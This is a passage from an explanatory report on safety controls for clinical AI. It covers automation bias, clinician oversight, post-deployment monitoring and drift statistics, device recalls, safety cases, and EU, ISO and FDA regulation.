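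*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study of doctors who kept using AI, reports that over three years in which half the examination rooms had AI, detection in the other rooms did not decline. The doctors were also gaining experience during those years, which could have hidden a loss of skill. According to the Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East*, doctors in the study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. Henry and East's letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), had drawn attention to these cancers and suggested that AI distracts doctors with trivial polyps. The team considers unmeasured differences between the patients more likely, because the cancers averaged about 2 cm across and were too large for AI to make much difference. This seems the better explanation, though neither side can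 prove its case with so few cancers.

AI might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. Concern about loss of skill is therefore reasonable, but the evidence is not yet conclusive.

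### Ways to protect independent judgement

One simple remedy is to make clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance in AI-assisted decisions generally. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used this order with 46 doctors in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The doctors answered multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answers.

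Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers. When the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. Doctors gave up their correct answer in only 2 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the model's answer in the citations, but in 15 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported it. Answering first therefore gives limited protection against a wrong answer that looks well documented. The experiment had no group that saw the model's answer first, so it does not show how much the order helped.

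Another approach is to warn clinicians about particular answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three other language models rated each recommendation, and their average rating set the colour. Doctors with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a useful gain, but it moves part of the checking from the doctor to other opaque models. If all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could make the doctor more confident in a wrong answer.

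Software can also impose a pause before it shows or carries out a recommendation. A pause gives the clinician time to think but no new information, and a 30-second pause on each of 100 scans would take 50 minutes of a radiologist's day. Pauses make more sense for rare and dangerous decisions, such as an unusually large dose. Alerts can also require clinicians to opt in to a recommendation, which 10 of the 11 clinicians whom Darla and colleagues interviewed preferred. An opt-out design makes following the AI the easiest choice for a busy doctor.

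Double reading, as in standard mammography screening, works best if each reader decides before seeing the other's opinion or the AI's, because a wrong mark on a mammogram can mislead both readers. The AI can also act as the second reader. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of bleeding inside the skull in which AI worked best in this role.

In delayed review, the AI acts first and a clinician checks the case afterwards. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this "human-on-the-loop" oversight and describes rules that pass uncertain cases to staff. For example, a chatbot could advise a patient with back pain, and a doctor could read the conversation that evening without the pressure of a full waiting room. But if the chatbot tells someone with a heart attack to rest at home, an evening review may come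 too late. Delayed review is therefore suitable only where the clinician can correct a mistake before it does serious harm.

### AI alone and AI with a clinician

Clinicians usually do better with AI than without it. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies. Of the 87 that compared clinicians with and without AI, 76 reported positive results. But a hospital that adds a clinician to check an AI system needs to know how the team compares with the AI alone. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 studies in which teams rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

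In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives median scores of 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for doctors without it, and the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later randomised trials, one on patient management and one that used AI as either a first or a second opinion. AI improved the doctors' performance in both, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

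The counts that Chanda and colleagues report make it possible to see how this happens. They imply the following results for the 736 answers in their experiment:

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 577 | 67 |
| AI wrong | 31 | 61 |

The AI alone was right 644 times (87.5%), and the doctors using it were right 608 times (82.6%). The doctors avoided 31 of the AI's 92 errors but gave 67 wrong answers when the AI was right.

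Let $e$ be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, $c$ the share of those in which the clinician still ends up right, and $f$ the share of the AI's correct answers that end in a wrong decision. Review reduces the number of errors only if

$$c\,e > f\,(1-e).$$

Here $e$ is 12.5%, $c$ is 34% and $f$ is 10%, so review prevented errors in about 4% of cases and introduced them in about 9%. At the same values of $c$ and $f$, review would have reduced errors overall only if the AI had been wrong more than about 24% of the time. As models improve, clinicians have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers they might wrongly change.

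Hospitals therefore cannot assume that review adds safety. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that such results contradict the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, that a person with a computer should outperform either alone. But the tests leave out much of what clinicians do, because someone had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down before the AI was given the case. Counting errors also treats them as equally serious, although stopping one tenfold insulin overdose could prevent more harm than dozens of minor mistakes would cause.

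### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

Toro-Tobon and colleagues call keeping a clinician in the loop a flawed solution because it shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In their example, a specialist considers a thyroid lump a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If the specialist follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. Overruling it requires extra documentation and may leave the specialist liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

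Following an AI tool's advice does not necessarily protect a doctor from liability. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected to be liable for harm caused by following wrong advice, and said the lack of clear law made such decisions feel "like standing on sand". When overruling the tool takes more work and following it carries no greater legal risk, a tired doctor has a reason to follow it, and may seldom use the formal authority to overrule it.

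In a June 2026 *Lancet* article summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure and automation bias often reduce clinicians' oversight of AI systems to symbolic approval. They want to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and use these systems. This would remove some of the pressure on clinicians but would not give them more time or make errors easier to see.

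The main argument for keeping clinicians in charge is that they can learn things the model is not given. A doctor can see that a patient looks much worse than the blood tests suggest, discover that the record belongs to someone else, or learn that the patient would refuse an operation. Patients also want this protection. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered a doctor's oversight of AI in endoscopy necessary. Their preference is a good reason to keep a doctor involved, but it does not show that the doctor will catch the AI's mistakes.

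The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a compromise proposed by the law professor Nicholson Price. For now, hospitals should give clinicians narrow, clearly defined oversight tasks, with training and support. In the longer term, regulators should evaluate AI systems as tools that can work safely without constant supervision, partly because many clinics have too few staff to provide it. This seems more realistic than asking every doctor to catch every kind of error. A doctor can reasonably check whether a recommendation fits a particular patient. But if a software update lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to 90%, a doctor who uses it on 20 patients a day would see only about one extra error a day and might not recognise it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* therefore makes developers responsible for validating updates and hospitals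 responsible for monitoring the results.

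## Monitoring after deployment

A hospital that counts a model's errors over thousands of patients can notice a decline too small for any one doctor to see. Monitoring is an external control that works as a loop:

1. The hospital records the model's inputs and outputs and, when they become known, the patients' diagnoses.
2. Software compares these records with a baseline, such as the results of local validation.
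3. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the software raises an alarm.
4. Staff work out what has changed.
5. They repair the model or the data, restrict the model's use, or withdraw it.

The first three steps work as well for an opaque model as for a readable one, and they are difficult mainly because diagnoses arrive slowly. Opacity causes more trouble when staff look for the cause of an alarm.

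### Changes in patients, disease and the link between them

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways the data can change after a model enters use.

| Name | What changes | Example | Detectable without confirmed diagnoses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | Older patients, a new way of collecting data | Yes |
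| Label shift | How common the disease is | Flu season | Partly |
| Concept drift | The chance of disease for a given input | New treatment or guideline | No |

Software can detect a change in inputs by comparing this month's patients with last year's. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, calculates the share of patients below each age in both periods and takes the largest gap between the two shares. With 500 patients in each period, a gap above about 9 percentage points would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If 40% of last year's patients were under 60 and only 25% of this month's are, the age mix has almost certainly changed.

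Hospitals can sometimes estimate a change in the frequency of a disease from the model's own outputs. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients with flu and 5% of those without it. If 10% of patients have flu, the model flags 13.5% of all patients. If it begins to flag 22%, the new share with flu is

$$\frac{0.22-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=20\%.$$

This calculation assumes that the model is as accurate as before. The share of patients flagged would also reach 22% if flu stayed at 10% and a fault raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. Only confirmed diagnoses can show which explanation is correct.

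Concept drift is the hardest change to notice. If a new drug greatly improves survival among elderly patients, a model that predicts death will keep giving them the same scores, which will now be too high. Monitoring the model's inputs and outputs won't reveal the problem, because neither has changed.

A change in the data also may not matter. The model might work equally well on older patients. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend a second test, of whether performance has fallen by more than a margin $\tau$ that the hospital chooses in advance:

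$$M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{after}} > \tau.$$

Here $M$ is a measure such as accuracy or sensitivity. The hospital can instead test whether current performance has dropped below a fixed minimum. Either test needs confirmed diagnoses.

### The number of cases needed

Suppose a cancer screening model had a sensitivity of 90% when a hospital introduced it, and the hospital wants to know if this falls to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of confirmed cancers it needs is

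$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}+0.84\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}}{0.9-0.8}\right)^2\approx 86.$$

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The square roots measure how much the result varies by chance, the first if sensitivity is still 90% and the second if it has fallen to 80%.

About one in 200 people screened has cancer, so it takes about 17,000 screenings to include 86 people with cancer. Smaller falls in performance take much longer to detect.

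| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cancers needed | Screenings needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 90% to 60% | 12 | 2,400 |
| From 90% to 80% | 86 | 17,200 |
| From 90% to 85% | 316 | 63,200 |
| From 90% to 80%, only in a group with a tenth of the cancers | 86 in that group | 172,000 |

These figures assume the original 90% is known exactly. If it was estimated from a test of the same size, the hospital needs about 199 cancers in each period to detect a fall to 80%.

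A hospital that screens 20,000 people a year would need about ten months to screen 17,200. It would then have to wait for the diagnoses. Cancers that the model flagged are usually confirmed within weeks, but missed ones may not be found until the patient has symptoms or attends the next screening, perhaps two years later.

Monitoring will tend to detect a rise in false alarms long before a rise in missed cancers, because nearly everyone screened is healthy. Detecting a fall in specificity from 98% to 97% takes only about 1,750 healthy people, or roughly a month of screening.

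### Tests that need fewer diagnoses

Dolin and colleagues propose label-efficient tests, which get more information from each confirmed diagnosis. In active labelling, for example, software selects the patients whose diagnoses would be most informative, such as those for whom several models give different predictions.

Suppose a model has cleared 10,000 scans, and 10 of them contain cancers that a radiologist would spot. Radiologists have time to reread 500. A random 500 would contain half a missed cancer on average. If eight of the missed cancers are among 1,000 scans on which several models disagree, rereading 500 of those would find about four. To estimate the overall miss rate, the hospital also has to sample some of the other scans and weight the results to correct for having chosen the 500 as likely to contain errors. Dolin and colleagues cite studies in which tests based on selected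 cases remained valid and became better at detecting changes.

The other two cancers in this example are on scans where all the models agree. If the models share a shortcut, many more errors could be among those scans, and active labelling would direct radiologists away from them.

Another way to save time is to use a substitute for the diagnosis, such as laboratory results, billing codes, or readmissions within 30 days instead of 90. But substitutes can mislead, as the billing codes behind the Epic sepsis model did. They can also drift. If a hospital changes how it bills for sepsis, the model's measured accuracy may change even though its predictions are as good as before.

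Hospitals can also check the results repeatedly instead of waiting for 86 cases. They would then detect a fall to 60% after about a dozen cancers. But a hospital that runs a separate test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It needs a stricter limit for each test, particularly if it also tests many groups of patients.

A cumulative sum chart detects gradual changes by adding up small shortfalls. Suppose the chart ignores the first 2 percentage points of any monthly shortfall and raises an alarm when the running total passes 10. If sensitivity is 5, 6 and 7 points below the baseline in three successive months, no single month may look alarming, but the chart adds 3, 4 and 5 to reach 12 and raises an alarm in the third month. Dolin and colleagues cite a study that used such charts to track the inputs of medical AI.

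### Alerts that prevent the event they predict

Monitoring is also harder when a model predicts something that treatment can prevent. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient in time, the predicted event does not happen and the alert looks like a false alarm.

Suppose a model predicts which patients on a ward will soon deteriorate. It flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of these would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff respond to every alert and prevent 40 of the 60 cases.

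| | Would deteriorate without extra treatment | Recorded as deteriorating |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with an alert | 60 | 20 |
| 900 patients without an alert | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 50% |

The model looks less accurate when staff respond well to its alerts, because fewer of the patients it flagged go on to deteriorate. A hospital that saw the recorded figures might withdraw a system that was preventing 40 cases of deterioration. Retraining on these records could be worse, because the new model would learn that patients like those flagged are fairly safe. Asthma looked protective in the pneumonia data for the same reason.

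Models that detect existing disease are less exposed to this problem. A biopsy confirms a cancer before anyone treats it, so successful treatment does not make a correct result look like a false alarm.

One remedy is to withhold a random share of alerts and track those patients. If the model produces 1,000 alerts a year and the hospital withholds 100, about 60 of those patients will deteriorate, which lets the hospital estimate the true predictive value to within about 10 percentage points. The ethical objection is that the alerts would have protected 40 of the 60. A randomised trial also withholds alerts from some patients, but it does so while doctors are still unsure whether the alerts help. Withholding them is much harder to defend once a hospital has good evidence that they do.

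The hospital could reduce the harm to patients by withholding alerts only for those just above the threshold, who probably have less to gain. But their results would provide little information about the patients at highest risk. The hospital could also briefly delay alerts instead of withholding them completely, and an ethics committee could set a number of harmed patients at which the experiment must stop.

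Modelling the treatment avoids withholding anything. If trials show that the treatment prevents two thirds of cases, the 20 recorded cases among treated patients imply

$$\frac{20}{1-\tfrac{2}{3}}=60$$

cases without treatment. The result depends heavily on the assumption. If the treatment really prevents only half of the cases, the same 20 records imply 40. A hospital could instead compare flagged patients who received the treatment with flagged patients who did not. But doctors may have left some patients untreated because they looked well, so the comparison has the same weakness as the TREWS study of sepsis alerts.

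### Surveillance plans and studies of monitoring

Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found post-deployment surveillance plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools. The review looked for gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may monitor their products without publishing a plan.

Research on monitoring in live use is also scarce. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews, which consistently recommended monitoring but agreed little on when a hospital should act or what it should do. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), by the same team, covers 18 empirical studies. Only some of these examined systems in live use, mostly in high-income settings and with an emphasis on radiology.

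### Recalls

Recalls give some idea of how often manufacturers or regulators find a problem after release. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) both counted recalls of FDA-authorised AI devices.

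| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43.4% of recalls within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days after authorisation |
| Most common problem | Diagnostic or measurement errors (109 of 182 recalls) | Problems with how people used the device (12 of 43 recalled devices) |

The studies disagree about the most common problem partly because they used different records. Lee and colleagues used the causes manufacturers gave for recalls, while Ren and colleagues used US adverse-event reports and European safety notices about the same devices. Lee and colleagues also counted a device again each time it was recalled, so their 182 recalls may involve far fewer separate faults.

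The share of recalls that came in the first year was about double that for all devices cleared by the same US route. This suggests that testing before release missed faults that soon appeared in use. When Lee and colleagues collected their data in November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues provide weaker evidence, finding that 7.8% of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. Some of this difference could reflect the type of device, since 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware were recalled, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices.

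The difference between hardware and software also makes recalls a poor measure of how often models fail. Many recalls may be for faulty hardware, while a model that slowly loses accuracy at one hospital may never be recalled. Lee and colleagues counted software updates only if they were labelled as recalls, so they would have missed faults that a manufacturer fixed in a routine update.

### Adverse-event reports

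In principle, hospital reports should reveal faults before a recall. But Ren and colleagues found no matching report in either the US or the European records for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes an analysis of 266 reports about devices with machine learning. Of these reports, 16% (about 43) involved actual harm, 9% involved consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% involved near misses. Nobody knows how many times clinicians used the devices, so the rate of harm can't be calculated. The reports also rarely show whether the model, the hardware or the user was at fault.

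Hospitals may never report a wrong prediction, because a missed cancer looks like an ordinary late diagnosis. ECRI, a US patient safety non-profit, surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine per cent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and does not measure how often errors occur, but the share who were unsure suggests that many organisations have no good way to detect them.

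The AI tools these respondents encountered most often were ambient scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations. Dolin and colleagues leave language models out of their framework because they bring additional problems, such as answers that vary from one attempt to the next. A hospital could track how often doctors correct a scribe's notes, but a fall in corrections might mean that the notes had improved or that doctors had stopped reading them carefully.

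### Drift found and repaired

Some hospitals have found that their models were getting worse. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive value fell over time while false positives increased. Positive predictive value can fall even when a model has not deteriorated. For a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it falls from 67% to 49% if the share of patients with the disease drops from 10% to 5%. It would also fall if doctors became better at preventing the event the model predicts. The rise in false positives makes real deterioration more likely, though successful prevention could also explain that rise.

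Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite a long-term study of models that predict sudden kidney injury. The models' performance drifted in different ways, and updating them could improve it. A hospital can therefore repair a model once it has noticed the problem and collected enough recent diagnoses.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

With an additive model, staff may be able to trace an alarm to its cause within hours. The model's score is a sum of curves, so any change in the average score equals the sum of the changes in each curve's average contribution. In the pneumonia data, for example, normal heart rates were all entered as zero. If a hospital with the same practice began to store the actual rates, the heart-rate curve's average contribution would jump while the others stayed about the same.

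A chest X-ray network provides no such breakdown, so staff have to test one suspicion at a time. They can start by running stored images through the current software again. If the scores differ from the original ones, someone has changed the software. If they match, the change is probably in the new images, the patients or the way staff record diagnoses. The hospital can then compare results by scanner, department and date. Even so, the cause may be something nobody thinks to check, like the inverted X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department.

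Statistical methods can narrow the search for the cause of drift. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change occurred, which could point to a cause such as a scanner installed that week, but Dolin and colleagues note that it does not show where in the data the change lies. They regard finding the cause as an open problem even setting opacity aside. If a disease becomes more common while its relationship to the inputs also changes, standard tests cannot separate the two effects without enough patients confirmed to have the disease and enough confirmed not to have it.

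A hospital can repair a network without knowing the cause of a problem, for example by returning to an earlier version or retraining on recent patients. Retraining may restore the average accuracy, but if the network is opaque, nobody can be sure that it hasn't learned a new shortcut. Some researchers favour continual learning, in which the model updates itself with each new batch of data. Dolin and colleagues object that this needs a steady supply of diagnoses, can make the model follow random fluctuations in the data, and leaves no fixed version to investigate when something goes wrong. Regulators can approve some planned updates in advance.

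Until staff find the cause, someone has to decide whether to keep using the system. In a talk reported in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, argued that before introducing a tool, hospitals should settle who has the authority to intervene. The article separates three decisions: overriding the system for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use. Suspending the system can be dangerous if staff depend on its alerts, so a hospital needs a plan for working without it.

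### The FDA's project with ECRI

In the same talk, on 18 November 2026, Schabacker announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in actual use. ECRI was looking for US hospitals to take part, but Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or names of participants. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December. The FDA had previously asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' real-world performance. The American Hospital Association responded on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

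According to a physician's blog post, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. If so, the first results are unlikely before 2028. Yesil describes the project as building infrastructure rather than enforcing rules.

ECRI has also expanded its device-problem reporting network to cover AI errors. It says no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong outputs or how often those errors reach patients. The reports could reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to measure, and the FDA project could supply the missing count of how often clinicians use each device.

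Pooling data would greatly shorten the wait for enough cases. Twenty hospitals that each screen 20,000 people a year would together reach 17,200 screenings in about 16 days, although they would still have to wait for the diagnoses. Pooling helps most when the same fault affects every hospital, such as after a bad software update. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% at one of the 20, pooled sensitivity falls only to 88.5%, so ECRI would also need to examine each hospital separately.

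### Harm before the alarm

Monitoring a model's errors can reveal a problem only after the errors have occurred. In the screening example, a hospital with 100 cancers a year would miss ten more annually if sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% and no radiologist caught the mistakes. Collecting the 86 cases for the test takes about ten months, and the last missed cancers might take another two years to appear. By then, the model would have missed nearly 30 extra cancers, and the test would still have a one in five chance of not detecting the drop.

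Hospitals can sometimes act before patients are harmed. A test of the inputs could detect images from a new scanner on the first day, and staff could stop using the model until they had validated it on those images. Rereading a sample of scans can also uncover a missed cancer while there is still time to treat it. But input tests do not detect concept drift, and a cancer found on rereading is still a near miss that the model caused.

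Comparing performance with a baseline also does little to reveal faults that were present from the start. A network that detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains would miss new emergency patients, who don't have drains yet, at the same rate every month, so its performance would never appear to fall. The hospital would find the fault only if it checked those patients separately or if a doctor noticed a pattern in the missed cases.

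## How safety cases and regulators combine the controls

Every control, including monitoring, misses some failures, so manufacturers use several together and argue that one will catch most of what another misses. This argument works only if the controls tend to fail on different cases. A safety case sets out this reasoning so that others can check it, and regulators decide how much evidence it needs.

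### Controls that fail together

Suppose 100 patients have a serious finding on an X-ray, and a model misses 10 of them. A clinician who catches 60% of those 10 leaves 4 missed. If the model's all-clear influences the clinician, who then catches only 30% of the 10, 7 are still missed.

The lower figure, 4%, is the product of the two miss rates, 10% and 40%. Multiplying them is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the clinician is no more likely to miss a finding the model missed than any other finding. Automation bias makes independence unlikely.

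Hiding the model's answer until the clinician has decided would remove the influence, but not necessarily the overlap, because some findings are hard for everyone:

| Findings | Number | Missed by the model | Clinician's miss rate | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 80 | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Subtle | 20 | 8 | 80% | 6.4 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 40% | 7.0 |

This clinician catches 60% of all the findings and never sees the model's output, but 7 patients still go undiagnosed.

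Engineers call a shared reason for failure a common cause. It could be a blurred image, a record that belongs to another patient, or a shortcut that two networks learned from the same hospital's data. One simple way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model. Suppose each of $n$ controls misses a fraction $p$ of dangerous cases, and a fraction $\beta$ of those misses have a cause that defeats every control. The chance that all of them miss a case is roughly

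$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^n.$$

If $p$ and $\beta$ are both 10%, the results are as follows:

| Controls | Cases missed by all, if independent | Cases missed by all, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |

Adding a fourth control achieves almost nothing here, so the manufacturer would do better to look for the common cause. It could also choose controls that work in different ways, such as a cap on a pump's dose, which does not depend on what a network learned or how tired a nurse is. However, a faulty glucose sensor could still cause errors in both a network and a suspension rule.

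Nobody can determine $\beta$ by inspecting an opaque network, so hospitals have to measure how the controls perform together. A hospital needs about 20 of a model's misses to tell whether clinicians catch 60% or 30% of them. If the model misses 10% of serious findings, collecting 20 misses takes 200 such findings, or 10,000 X-rays if one in 50 shows a serious finding. Trials like MASAI avoid this problem by testing the model and the radiologists as one system, but only for failures common enough to appear in the trial.

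### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this tool is acceptably safe for deciding the order in which radiologists at this hospital read X-rays". Its writers divide this claim into smaller ones, usually one for each hazard, until they can support each directly with a test result, a proof or a design document. They also state their assumptions, for example that radiologists read every X-ray the same day.

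In England, the NHS has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that introduce it. Both require a hazard log and a safety case report.

The main advantage of a safety case is that a reviewer can see which evidence supports which claim. In a folder of test results, a reviewer could see an excellent AUC and miss that there were no results for patients without chest drains. But people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they may look mainly for supporting evidence. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

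### AMLAS, from hazard to evidence

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a trained model. Festor and colleagues applied it to the AI Clinician. It has six stages, illustrated here with a model that moves X-rays showing a collapsed lung to the front of the reading queue:

1. **Scope.** The team starts from a hazard of the whole system, such as a patient with a collapsed lung waiting hours for a diagnosis. It decides how much of the protection must come from the model and how much from other controls.
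2. **Requirements.** The team turns the model's share into something measurable, for example that it must detect 95% of collapsed lungs, including on slightly rotated images. Clinicians check that meeting this requirement would really control the hazard.
3. **Data.** The team specifies what data it needs and justifies any gaps. It keeps separate sets for training, for tests during development and for final verification.
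4. **Training.** Developers train the model, test it and record the reasons for their choices.
5. **Verification.** People with some independence from the developers check the model against each requirement, using data that the developers have not used, or a mathematical proof where one is feasible.
6. **Deployment.** The team connects the model to the hospital's systems, tests the whole arrangement in realistic conditions and plans what will happen when the model is wrong.

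At every stage, the team writes down its claim and the evidence for it, so a reviewer can trace a test result back to the hazard that made the test necessary.

Opacity leaves a gap between the requirements and the hazard. Suppose 80% of the collapsed lungs in the verification data already have a chest drain, and the model detects 99% of these but only 79% of the others. Its overall detection rate is

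$$0.8\times99\%+0.2\times79\%=95\%,$$

so it meets the requirement while missing about a fifth of the patients who most need it. A team that suspected this could require 95% detection in patients without drains. If nobody suspects it, every claim in the safety case has evidence and the conclusion is still wrong.

Reviewers could read an additive model's graphs to find some of the problems the team missed, but with an opaque network they have to assume that the team thought of everything important. An honest team would state this assumption in its safety case and rely more on controls that do not depend on it, such as a radiologist reading every X-ray within an hour.

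A 2025 proposal would add evidence from post hoc explanations to NHS safety cases. Its example is simulated, so it shows where such evidence could fit in a safety case but not that the evidence would expose a real hazard. Explanations could reasonably support a narrow claim, such as that a known hospital marker had little influence on the tested images. They give much weaker support to the claim that no shortcuts remain, because explanation methods performed poorly in experiments when users did not know what to look for.

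### European law

No EU law requires an interpretable model. The Medical Device Regulation, like ISO 14971, puts safe design ahead of protective measures and warnings, but it requires manufacturers to reduce risks only as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A manufacturer could therefore defend an opaque image classifier that finds more cancers than any interpretable alternative. The defence would be weaker for a risk score based on laboratory results if an additive model were just as accurate, because the manufacturer would have rejected a safer design without any benefit to patients. This argument is based on the wording of the regulation, which does not mention interpretable models.

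The regulation also requires software to give repeatable and reliable results in line with its intended use. This is easier to show for a classifier that always gives the same image the same score than for a chatbot whose answers vary.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Most diagnostic software falls into this group. Manufacturers must manage risks in the same order of preference, control the quality of their data, keep technical records and logs, design for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must also be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly. A manufacturer could plausibly meet the transparency duty for an opaque model by explaining what the score means, how accurate it is for different patients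 and when not to rely on it.

Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models, such as large language models, to give technical information to the firms that build on them. Under the Act as passed, the high-risk duties for medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check the current start date before planning around 2027.

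### ISO guidance on machine learning

ISO/TS 24971-2, the June 2026 guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, does not ban opaque models either. Its final draft left the requirements of ISO 14971 unchanged and explained how to meet them, with examples of hazards and questions for identifying more. Under the draft, manufacturers should set acceptance criteria at the start of development. A team that sets them after seeing the results can easily choose a standard its model already meets.

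NSF highlights how the guidance handles autonomy and updates. One annex has an autonomy scale from level 0, where the device only supports a person, to level 5, where it acts entirely on its own and keeps learning. The guidance also distinguishes between retraining a model, changing its underlying concept, and letting it learn continuously, because each has different risks.

ISO excluded large language models and generative AI from the guidance, so manufacturers of devices that use them must work out for themselves how ISO 14971 applies.

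### FDA change control plans

In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA approve a range of changes in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, but *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, notes that FDA accepted them as early as 2020.

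A plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For a sepsis model, it might allow retraining on recent records every six months but no new inputs or uses. Each version might have to catch at least 80% of sepsis cases, with no more false alarms than before and no age group falling more than 5 percentage points behind. If a version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another submission; otherwise, hospitals keep the old one.

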